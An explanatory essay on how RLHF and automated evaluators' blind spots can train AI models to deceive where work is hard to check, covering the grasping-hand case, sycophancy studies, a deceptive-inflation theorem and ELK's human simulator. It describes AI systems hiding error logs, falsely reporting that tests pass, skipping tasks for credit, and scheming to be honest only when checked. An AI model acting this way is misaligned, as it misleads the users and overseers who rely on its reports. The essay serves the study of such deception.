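# How evaluators' blind spots can train AI models to deceive only where their work is hard to check

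## What evaluators miss, and how training uses their judgments

Developers train AI systems partly by having an evaluator score their output and then making high-scoring output more frequent. The evaluator can be a person, another model or an automatic test. Every evaluator has blind spots, which are kinds of output for which it cannot reliably tell right from wrong, or honest from misleading. One worry is that training rewards misleading output where the evaluator does not notice it. The model could then end up honest on work that is easy to check and misleading on the rest, without any hidden plan to deceive.

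OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which people trained simulated robots by watching pairs of short video clips and picking the better one. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to have a grip. Even careful raters could have made this mistake, since a flat picture gives little sense of depth. OpenAI's researchers drew thick white lines into the scene so that raters could judge how far away things were. DeepMind (2020) later cited the case as an example of how inaccurate human feedback corrupts what a system learns.

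### From ratings to training

The hand learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to produce output that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, set out the procedure the same year. The system acts according to its policy, a neural network that maps its observations to actions. The software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour, and a rater says which is better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly, and the cycle repeats. The procedure uses a reward model because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. In these experiments,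 raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

The reward model turns choices into scores by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r(A) is the reward it predicts for clip A, added up over the clip's length. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting r until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible.

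In the hand example, raters compare a clip of a hovering hand with one of a grasping hand, filmed from an angle where the two look alike. They will pick each about half the time, so the fit gives both the same reward. A clip of an obvious failure, with the hand off to one side, loses to both. The policy update therefore favours hovering and grasping over failing, but does not favour grasping over hovering. If hovering is easier to find by trial and error, training will produce hovering.

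Christiano and colleagues allowed for raters' mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random, which accounts for inattention. Random mistakes average out over hundreds of comparisons, but the mistake about the hand does not, because the camera misleads every rater in the same direction.

With language models the loop is much the same, with written responses in place of clips. Developers usually train the model on example answers before starting reinforcement learning. The evaluator is no longer always a person. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as improving mainly through written principles and rubrics that another model applies, and through verifiers, which are programs that check answers. These evaluators have different blind spots from a hurried human's, but training uses their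 scores in the same way.

The experiment people most often cite for the worry above, on reading questions and programming problems, comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes three quantities. True quality is what the developers want, for instance that a program is correct. Establishing it can take several experts with no time limit, which rules it out for large-scale training. The evaluator's rating is a person's verdict under ordinary working conditions, usually with a time limit. The training reward is the number the learning algorithm receives, typically from a reward model that imitates such ratings.

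A system can exploit a gap between the training reward and the rating, or a gap between the rating and true quality. Wen and colleagues illustrate the first with a summarising model that earned good scores on its reward, an automatic metric called ROUGE, by writing barely readable summaries. Any reader could have rejected those summaries. The second gap is worse because the reader approves the bad output. It is also harder for a model to learn to exploit, since the model never receives the human rating directly and has to find something that scores well with both the reward model and people. This is much easier if the reward model has inherited its raters' weaknesses. When an automatic test supplies the reward, the reward and the rating are the same number, so only the gap between the rating and true quality remains. The usual measure of that gap is the false positive rate, which is the share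 of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts as right.

### What makes work hard to check

A task is hard to check when the evaluator cannot verify its result with the time, information or expertise available. Sometimes the evaluator cannot see the deciding fact, as with the hand, or when reading an agent's final report without the record of what the agent did. Often the evaluator has too little time. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues typically answered in three to five seconds. Text takes longer to judge, and some faults in it take much longer to find than others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in model responses. Agreement between workers reached 0.94 for refusals to answer but only 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Anyone can see a refusal, but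 finding a factual error means looking things up.

Extra time does not help an evaluator who lacks the relevant knowledge, and for some tasks checking takes the same knowledge as solving. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) tested 37 language models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. Sudoku and mathematical problems were well suited to checking. A Sudoku may need a long search to solve, but checking a finished grid only means going through the rows, columns and boxes. Questions in specialised science or social science were not well suited to checking, because a checker that does not know the answer has little basis for judging one.

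So a task that is hard to do may be easy to check. But Lu and colleagues found that models were generally better at verifying the kinds of problem they were better at solving. They also found a weakness specific to models as evaluators. The more a solver's answers resembled the checker's own, the more often the checker accepted wrong ones. The models they tested had at most 72 billion parameters and are no longer near the frontier, so the size of the effect may have changed. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that replacing human raters with a model removes the blind spots.

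Work is much easier to check in some fields than in others. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional tasks, finds that software engineering, data science and scientific research usually produce something that one can run or reproduce, whereas work in finance, law and healthcare is judged on factual grounding and compliance with professional rules as well as correctness. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) tried to measure such differences across the whole US economy. They had language models score 17,951 job tasks on how feasible it would be to train an AI system to do them by reinforcement learning, using eight scales from 1 to 10. The verification scale ranged from code that compiles to the outcomes of psychotherapy. Verification and task variability received the lowest scores of the eight.

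On the combined index, computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1 out of 100, office and administrative support 53.2, and business and financial occupations 50.4. These averages are only a loose guide to checkability, since they mix all eight scales and score physical tasks as zero. The scores are also language models' opinions. Three models ranked the occupations almost identically, which is stronger evidence that the scores are consistent than that they are accurate.

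Even in the fields at the top, a program can check only part of what matters to people. Spangher and colleagues collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and measured how much of people's shared preferences could be predicted from checks a program can run. The result ranged from 13% to 80%. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, automatic checks of correctness did little better than chance at predicting which answer would be accepted. Some of this reflects taste rather than undetected falsehood, since people may prefer an elegant proof to a clumsy one when both are correct. Still, the results are a reason not to treat all coding work as checked and all legal work as unchecked. A blind spot can cover just part of a task. For example, a test suite can confirm that a program returns the right values on the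 tested inputs, while the agent's explanation of what it changed goes unverified.

### Which way raters lean

People who rate text make systematic mistakes, as the raters of the hand did. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer in a cautious or an authoritative tone, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with their own careful annotations of a subset of the responses. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive responses. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether sounding confident raised the ratings or better answers tended to sound more confident.

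Evaluators also tend to reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,000 human comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness helped too, and no single feature shifted the probability by more than 6 percentage points. They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A preference for detail could account for much of this, because the bare correction told the user they were wrong without explaining why. It is more troubling that, on the hardest misconceptions, the endorsement still beat a properly explained correction 45% of the time. Human crowdworkers without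 internet access usually preferred the explained correction, but they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

Raters can still be useful despite these blind spots. Selecting the best of many responses with the same reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy, because the model also rewarded truth. If we know an evaluator's bias, we can tell which falsehoods have an advantage, but not whether training will produce them.

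### Error, behavioural deception and scheming

Suppose a coding agent finishes a job and reports "all tests pass", but the report is false. This could have happened in at least three ways.

The agent may have made an error, such as running the tests on an old copy of the code or misreading the output. In that case, nothing in training favoured the false report over a true one.

Alternatively, during training, the evaluator may have read the agent's reports without rerunning the tests. Reports of success would then have scored well whether or not they were true, and an honest "two tests still fail" would have scored worse. After enough updates, the agent writes "all tests pass" when the tests have failed or when it has not run them. This is behavioural deception, meaning output that systematically produces false beliefs in the evaluator because training rewarded producing them. The term implies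 no conscious intent, so it can also describe the hovering hand.

In the last version, the agent has its own goals beyond the job and makes the false report to serve them. It might conceal the failures because developers would retrain or withdraw it if they saw them. Scheming means deceiving evaluators as part of a plan to protect or advance such goals.

A single false report cannot show whether the cause is behavioural deception, scheming or error, because the report reads the same in all three cases, but what to expect next differs. Rerunning the tests during training and scoring reports against the results removes the reward that sustained the behavioural deception. A scheming agent could respond to the same change by reporting honestly wherever tests are rerun and waiting for a better opportunity to deceive. Errors should show no particular tendency to make the agent's work look better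 than it is.

Wen and colleagues instead distinguish misleading behaviour that developers induce on purpose for research from misleading behaviour that arises from ordinary training. They call the second kind "unintended" because the developers did not intend it, which leaves open whether the model has intentions.

### Two claims

The worry about blind spots contains two claims that are easy to conflate. The first is that training tends to produce misleading outputs where the evaluator cannot tell them from honest ones, because they can earn as much reward or more. The second is that the deception stays inside these blind spots, so the model develops a context partition, a stable difference in honesty between contexts that evaluators check well and contexts that they do not.

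The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Training in one context can affect behaviour in another, which is known as spillover. An agent that learned to write false test reports might start to mislead people even where they would catch it, or honesty that training enforced on checkable work might carry over to work that nobody can check. An experiment in which raters accept more wrong answers after training is evidence about the first claim, but it doesn't test the second unless it also measures honesty where checking is good.

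The second claim matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust a model. Ordinary audits of checkable work have some chance of catching deception that spills over into that work. But if the deception stays confined to work that nobody can check, a model can pass every such audit, and auditors will learn almost nothing about how it behaves on the uncheckable work.

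## Theory: when incomplete checking makes deception pay

Suppose that a coding agent's tests have failed and it has to report on them to the evaluator. The rewards in this example are an illustration and come from no experiment. An honest report of failure earns 0.2. A false claim of success earns 1 if the evaluator misses it and −1 if the evaluator catches it, which happens with probability q. On average, the false claim earns

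(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q,

which is more than 0.2 whenever q is below 0.4. If the evaluator catches one false claim in ten (q = 0.1), the claim earns 0.8 on average and training reinforces it. If the evaluator catches nine in ten (q = 0.9), it earns −0.8 and training suppresses it. The experiments on bluffing in a later section involve a threshold of the same kind.

The break-even point depends on the rewards as well as on the checking. Raising the reward for an honest report of failure from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the break-even point to q = 0.2, and so does raising the penalty from 1 to 3. Neither change helps much when the evaluator catches almost nothing. At q = 0.1, deterring deception would take either a reward above 0.8 for honestly reporting failure, which leaves the agent little reason to get the tests to pass, or a penalty above 7.

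Suppose the agent does two kinds of job, one with q = 0.9 and one with q = 0.1. A model that cannot tell them apart must behave the same way on both, so only the average q matters. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is 0.5 and the model stays honest everywhere, even on jobs where a false claim would usually go uncaught. If 80% of the jobs are poorly checked, the average is 0.26 and the model deceives everywhere, even on jobs where the evaluator catches 90% of false claims. The model switches from honesty to deception when poorly checked jobs reach 62.5% of the total.

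A model that can tell well-checked jobs from poorly checked ones earns the most reward by being honest on the first kind and deceptive on the second, whatever the mix. With equal shares, this earns 0.5 per failed job, compared with 0.2 for honesty everywhere. With 80% poorly checked jobs, it earns 0.68, compared with 0.48 for deception everywhere. A model therefore gains by learning to tell the two kinds apart. Adding more well-checked jobs can make a model that lacks this ability honest, but a model that has it still earns the most by deceiving on the poorly checked jobs.

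A context partition therefore needs both uneven checking and a model that can tell the contexts apart. Even then, the arithmetic shows only that a partition would get the most reward, and training might not find it.

### What the evaluator sees and believes

The calculation takes q as given. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts a step earlier, with an evaluator who sees only part of what happened and has to guess the rest. Examples include a ChatGPT user who rates an answer without seeing the web pages it was based on and a rater who reads the log of an agent's session.

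In their model, the agent's work passes through a sequence of states, s. Adding up the true reward of each state gives the return G(s), which measures how good the sequence really was. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log, and several different sequences can produce the same log. From the log the evaluator forms a belief, which assigns a probability B(s′ | O(s)) to each sequence s′ that might have produced it. The evaluator then values the log at the average return under that belief:

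G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

The probability that the evaluator prefers one log over another follows the same formula as in ordinary RLHF, with these believed returns in place of the true ones. The training software is designed as if the evaluator saw everything. Given enough comparisons, it recovers G_obs, up to a constant, and uses it as G.

Developers want a policy π with a high J(π), the average of G over the sequences π produces. Training instead favours a high J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the same sequences. A policy can raise J_obs by making good things happen or by making the evaluator believe they happened. For instance, the hovering robot hand has the same G_obs as a grasping one.

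### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors an evaluator can make about a sequence. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Either error is zero if there is no such excess. A policy's own two errors are the averages of these over the sequences it produces. Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference policy, the one that is truly best by J.

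- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but also a lower J.

Scott Emmons, a co-author, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with an example from his childhood when Filan (2024) interviewed him for episode 33 of the podcast AXRP. His parents had told him to clean the house, and he wanted to go and play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation, because it makes the house look cleaner than it is. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so that his parents see him working while they try to watch television, would be overjustification. They learn something true, but the cleaning takes longer and they miss their programme.

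Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, where people give something up to demonstrate a quality they really have. Emmons pointed out that here the evaluator bears the loss, while the agent's reward goes up. Filan also suggested that someone worried about what an AI is doing might gladly accept that loss. That seems right to me only in the sense that information has a value the reward function may leave out.

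The main theorem links these two behaviours to what training selects. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

The proof is short. For any sequence, at least one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

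average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J.

The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger, and the left-hand side must be larger too. That is possible only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. If overestimation is higher, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because J_obs is also higher. If underestimation is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because J is also lower.

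The theorem proves that if RLHF goes wrong at its optimum when the evaluator sees only part of what happens, the policy either misleads the evaluator more than the best policy would or gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. This holds for any beliefs the evaluator might have, however foolish. But the theorem leaves open which of the two behaviours will appear and how large the errors will be, and it doesn't apply when the best-looking policy really is the best. It therefore does not prove that such training produces deception.

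Neither definition refers to what the agent knows or intends. Emmons told Filan that this was deliberate, since an agent can learn by trial and error to do whatever leaves people with flattering false beliefs. Deceptive inflation is therefore a form of behavioural deception, and the theorem doesn't address scheming. Filan pointed out that whether a policy counts as deceptive can then depend on how bad the evaluator is at forming true beliefs. Emmons gave the example of a robot that innocently opens a fridge and a confused owner who concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He said the definition fits our intuitions best for policies produced by training. Training would lead the robot to open fridges if doing so earned it more approval.

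Using the truly best policy as the reference also has some odd consequences. That policy may leave the evaluator with false beliefs, and a policy that misleads the evaluator less than that does not count as deceptive. Another policy may count as deceptive partly because the best policy would have kept the evaluator unusually well informed. The researchers considered letting readers choose their own reference, but Emmons said this changed the meaning of the definition too much.

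### An assistant that hides error messages

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs those drivers. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, try CUDA with ordinary logging, or try it with an instruction that discards error messages. The evaluator reads the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. A hidden failure subtracts a further r, because people dislike having errors hidden from them.

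A log that confirms the drivers and then goes silent has two possible explanations. Either the assistant stopped, for a return of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to the second explanation. The silent log then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r), while a log with a visible error is worth −4. Hiding the error looks better than showing it whenever

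h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the evaluator would prefer honest logging only if more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. With r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%. A strong dislike of hidden errors therefore protects only an evaluator who is also suspicious of silence.

The values below assume r = 1 and a 50% chance that the CUDA installation succeeds. They come from the formulas that Lang and colleagues derive.

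| After installing the drivers | True value, J | Apparent value, J_obs, if h = 0.5 | Apparent value, J_obs, if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At h = 0.5, training selects the policy that hides errors, although honest logging is better. The evaluator overestimates the error-hiding policy by 1.5 on average, so this is deceptive inflation. At h = 0.9, training selects honest logging.

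More suspicion does not always help, though. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. With h = 0.9, stopping has an apparent value of −4.4, because the evaluator takes the silence for a hidden failure. Trying CUDA with ordinary logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so training selects it. To show that it is not hiding a failure, the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, which is called overjustification. If the evaluator were less suspicious, training would instead select a policy that hides errors. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion makes ordinary RLHF select the right policy.

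In the break-even calculation, q was the chance of catching a particular false claim, whereas h is a general suspicion of silence. Better checking never hurt an honest report in that calculation, because real checking separates honest cases from dishonest ones. Suspicion alone does not, so it also penalises an assistant that is silent because it rightly did nothing.

In a second example, an assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for it. Ordinary logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log. The assistant can prove success with a long, detailed log, but the evaluator would rather not read one. If the evaluator tends to assume that no error means success, training selects an assistant that skips NumPy and gets credit for installing it. If the evaluator is distrustful, training selects the long log. The best policy,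 installing NumPy with ordinary logging, is never selected, because skipping the installation produces the same log without risking a visible error. Skipping NumPy is deceptive inflation even though the assistant makes no false statement.

Lang and colleagues simulated both examples with an artificial evaluator. In the first, the switch from hiding errors to logging them occurred exactly where the formula predicts. In the second, the results matched except in four cases. These simulations confirm the algebra, but they provide no evidence about how real raters behave, because the evaluator was built to follow the model's assumptions.

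### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the evaluator's beliefs do not adjust to the policy under evaluation, which is why the model can reward deception. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs would equal J, and deception would gain nothing, if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knows that the assistant always tries the installation and hides errors would read every silent log as a failure. The apparent value of hiding errors would then fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3. Lang and colleagues call full knowledge of the policy unrealistic, which is fair, since the policy keeps changing during training and raters see only samples of its work.

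The evaluator in the model is otherwise quite capable. They have one stable set of values and can work out an expected return, though their choices include some random noise. Real people do not reliably have stable values or work out expected returns. The researchers consider these assumptions optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

Answering more cleverly would not always help either. In one of their examples, an agent has three actions, and the third is best, but no set of answers from the evaluator makes it the clear winner. The evaluator cannot tell the results of the second and third actions apart, and the third occasionally produces the result of the first. If the evaluator prefers the ambiguous result, training selects the second action, which produces it every time. If the evaluator prefers the other result, training selects the first action.

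Other assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to language models. It describes the optimal policy after unlimited comparisons, and a real training run may stop well short of that. It also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment. Lang and colleagues exclude cases where an AI system directly tells people how its actions turned out, such as an asset manager that reports gains it has not made. Finally, the evaluator's only handicap in the 2024 model is missing information, so the model does not directly represent someone who can see a whole mathematical proof but cannot follow it, even though that person is in a similar position.

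The model also assumes one of the two conditions for a partition, because the agent sees the full state even though the evaluator does not. Suppose an environment mixes jobs whose logs show everything with jobs whose logs conceal failures, and conduct on one job has no effect on the others. On the fully visible jobs, G_obs equals G for an evaluator who believes the log, so the behaviour that looks best is the best. On the others, hiding failures may look better. The policy with the highest J_obs would then be honest on the first kind of job and deceptive on the second. But this assumes the policy can choose separately in every state. A neural network uses the same weights for both kinds of job, so training on one can change what it does on the other.

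### Recovering the true reward

Part of the problem is that the software is built on the assumption that the evaluator saw everything. If developers knew what the evaluator believed after seeing each log, they could interpret the ratings correctly. For example, if an evaluator approves of the hovering hand while believing it has grasped the object, their approval is evidence that they value grasping.

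Lang and colleagues work out how much this would achieve. With unlimited comparisons and known beliefs, the ratings reveal the average of G under each belief, up to a constant. Two possible return functions fit the same ratings if their difference averages to zero under every belief. The difference must also be something that rewards for individual states can add up to. The researchers call the set of such differences the ambiguity and write it as

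ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here B is the table of beliefs, and its kernel, ker B, contains every difference between return functions that averages to zero under those beliefs. Γ adds up state rewards into returns, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function it can produce. If zero is the only function the two sets share, the ratings determine the true return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

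In the NumPy example, the silent log has two explanations, but the ratings of the other logs determine the rewards those explanations share, which is enough to work out the rest and remove the ambiguity. The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, adding 100 to the value of success with error messages off and subtracting 100 from the value of ordinary success would not change any rating. An agent trained on this altered reward would switch error messages off.

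In simulations of four settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, a CUDA setting, the policy it learned still hid errors. Ambiguity remained in that setting and in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. They also construct a case where a reward function that fits the ratings leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does, so knowing the evaluator's beliefs does not guarantee improvement. However, they prove that when no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only limited errors in the inferred return.

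People do not assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer system, so nobody could write down a real person's beliefs in this form. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead use beliefs about features, which are higher-level properties such as "the proof is correct". Each history has a true strength for each feature, and the evaluator estimates those strengths from what they observe. The true return is the sum of the true strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator values that feature. The rating is the same sum calculated with the believed strengths. This version also covers an evaluator who sees everything but misjudges it.

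The true return can be recovered if the feature strengths of every possible history are a linear combination of the feature strengths that the evaluator believes are present across the available observations. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete. Roughly, the evaluator's beliefs must vary enough across observations for their ratings to reveal how they value everything that can happen. If an evaluator never suspects a hidden error when reading any log, their ratings contain no information about how much they mind hidden errors. Developers could get that information by showing them some sessions in which the hidden error is obvious. The evaluator can be wrong about other sessions, as long as the developers know what the evaluator believes happened in those sessions.

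Developers could replace the evaluator's exact belief model with another that is complete and can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the exact one allows, a property Lang and Forré call covering. A model has this property when a linear map can translate its features into the evaluator's features in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal representations of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, because interpretability research has found linear maps from language models' representations to concepts that people understand. Their paper is theoretical, and they describe the proposal as preliminary.

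The proposal works only if a model represents what really happened separately from what the evaluator believes happened, and if developers can tell the two apart. The ratings do not guarantee this, because a reward model could fit them perfectly by predicting the evaluator's beliefs. Training against such a reward model, called a human simulator, would again maximise J_obs.

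## Theory: one learned rule can look honest in one place and deceptive in another

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the human simulator, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. A human simulator always follows the same rule, which is to say what a person would believe, so it is honest where people judge correctly and misleading where they don't.

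### The diamond in the vault

The diamond sits in a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs the building. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to highly rated ones. Some sequences it finds are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might end with a convincing fake on the pedestal. The two videos look the same, so people rate them equally.

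However, to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must represent the fake in some form. The developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. For instance, they could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer truthfully when the tampering is subtle.

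At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position in that representation and bases its answer on it. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

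If the diamond stays put, both reporters answer "yes". If a thief carries it off in front of the camera, both answer "no". If a thief swaps it for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The training data contain no perfect fakes, because nobody could label them reliably, so both reporters fit the data equally well.

Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator. Suppose, as an illustration, that people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong. The direct translator's answers differ from those 10 labels, and training corrects each difference as if it were an error. A human simulator that reproduces people's mistakes matches all 1,000 labels.

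A human simulator predicts what people will believe, so it gives false answers whenever they would be fooled, without needing a separate way to tell well-checked jobs from poorly checked ones. If the vault's AI chose its actions based on the reporter's answers, it would again have a reason to tamper in ways that people would miss.

### Why better labels may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to add cases in which an observer would be fooled but someone else knows the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will conclude that nobody tampered with the camera. In this case, a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator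 gives the right one.

But a reporter could also fit these labels by simulating a more careful person who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. This reporter would fail only on tampering that relies on something no person understands, such as an unfamiliar effect in the camera's transistors. Giving people AI assistants would extend what they understand, but a reporter could simulate the assisted person too. Similarly, a better evaluator in ordinary training would shrink the blind spot, but we still couldn't tell whether the model had learned to tell the truth or to match the evaluator's judgments.

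Developers could also try to reward a property that only honest reporters have. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its 2021 report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers. It would use them to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video, and then describe that situation.

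These arguments show what could go wrong but not how likely it is. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They also find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already worked out what happened and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. They say it isn't obvious which of the two would result from training.

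A reporter takes the video as given, but an agent that describes its own work can choose what to do, what to log and what to mention. These choices all affect what the evaluator believes, so an agent that aims to please has more ways to mislead than the human simulator does.

### Four accounts of what the model has learned

A coding agent might report honestly on tests that the evaluator reruns, but exaggerate how much of the specification it has implemented, which nobody checks. Researchers have proposed several explanations for behaviour like this.

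The agent may have learned a single rule, which is to do whatever the evaluator will score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, 2026) describes a family of such motives. A fitness-seeking model aims at reward, or at something closely tied to it, such as being the model that developers deploy. The main argument for expecting this, given in Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), is that a model with any other aim will sometimes score lower than it could, and training will then push it towards pursuing the score. Kokotajlo also gives reasons for doubt. Conflicts between the model's aim and the score may be rare, training eventually ends, and the model may instead learn a simpler aim that went along with reward in training. Humans also learn from reward, and most are not obsessed with it.

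Alternatively, the agent may have separate habits and switch between them depending on features of the task. It might report carefully on a job with a test suite but optimistically when asked for a written summary. Kokotajlo calls this an if-else compromise. He compares it to someone who follows their activist group's principles when volunteering and their employer's at work, and never connects the two.

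The feature that triggers the behavior may have nothing to do with checking. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which a small neural network learned to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training, so the network learned to head for that corner first. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the network went straight past it. An agent could likewise learn to report carefully on anything that looks like code if the code in its training usually came with tests.

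Kokotajlo and two other forecasters estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an imagined future AI system that could automate research engineering. They gave the pursuit of reward 50%, 5% and 20%. They gave if-else compromises, which include any goals that alternate by context, 80%, 90% and 80%. Because that category is so broad, the higher numbers only loosely support the idea of separate habits of honesty. Eli Lifland, one of the three, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that exact goals are so hard to predict that any specific guess is unlikely to be right.

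Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) proposes a messier explanation, based mainly on his work with two of Anthropic's Claude models. He thinks these models try to appear successful on many kinds of task, but mostly through a collection of loose heuristics that scored well in training. One heuristic might be to skip a part of the job that is likely to fail visibly, and another to list everything that went well. He suspects that these heuristics work more like a person's subconscious drives, helped along by motivated reasoning, than like a plan. The line between loose heuristics and separate habits is blurry, but I think the main difference is that a model switches cleanly from one habit to another when the kind of task changes, whereas heuristics overlap and turn up in tasks where they don't raise the score.

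Finally, the agent may be scheming. Mallen describes a schemer as performing well in training so that developers will deploy it, giving it power to pursue some long-term goal. It would tell the truth or exaggerate depending on which served that goal.

### What each account predicts

The table compares the accounts' predictions under three changes an experimenter could make. Greenblatt and Mallen state some of these predictions, and I inferred the others from how they and Kokotajlo describe the accounts.

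| Account | A hard-to-check task becomes checkable | Developers tell the model who will check | A user asks whether it finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the evaluator | Becomes honest once it recognises the check | Is honest about whatever that evaluator could catch | Gives the answer it expects to score best |
| Separate habits | Changes only after retraining, if the task looks the same | Changes little, unless such announcements trigger a habit | Follows its habit for direct questions |
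| Loose heuristics | Improves partly, and mostly after retraining | Improves unevenly | Usually admits what is missing |
| Scheming | Becomes honest once it recognises the check | Is honest if the check seems real, and perhaps also if developers say nobody will check | Admits it if a lie would probably come out |

If developers start checking a task without telling the model, the model doesn't change until they train it on the new scores. An experiment should therefore test the effect of checking separately from the effect of announcing it. If the model becomes more honest as soon as developers tell it about a check, before any retraining, separate habits are a less likely explanation. They are still possible if similar announcements appeared in training and came to trigger the honest habit.

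Evaluator-pleasing models might adapt quickly when scoring changes. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a later Redwood Research essay, Mallen argues that such a model already pursues high scores and mainly needs to learn what now earns them. A little training might be enough, or just a description of the new scoring if the model trusts it. If developers have lied about scoring before, the model may ignore the description, and its behaviour will then look like a fixed habit.

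If a model quickly improved when its work was checked, we still couldn't tell whether it was pleasing the evaluator or scheming, because we would expect the improvement in either case. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says the same problem applies to training as a whole. Fitness-seekers, schemers and well-tuned collections of heuristics would all behave in whichever way training rewards most, and would differ only in new circumstances.

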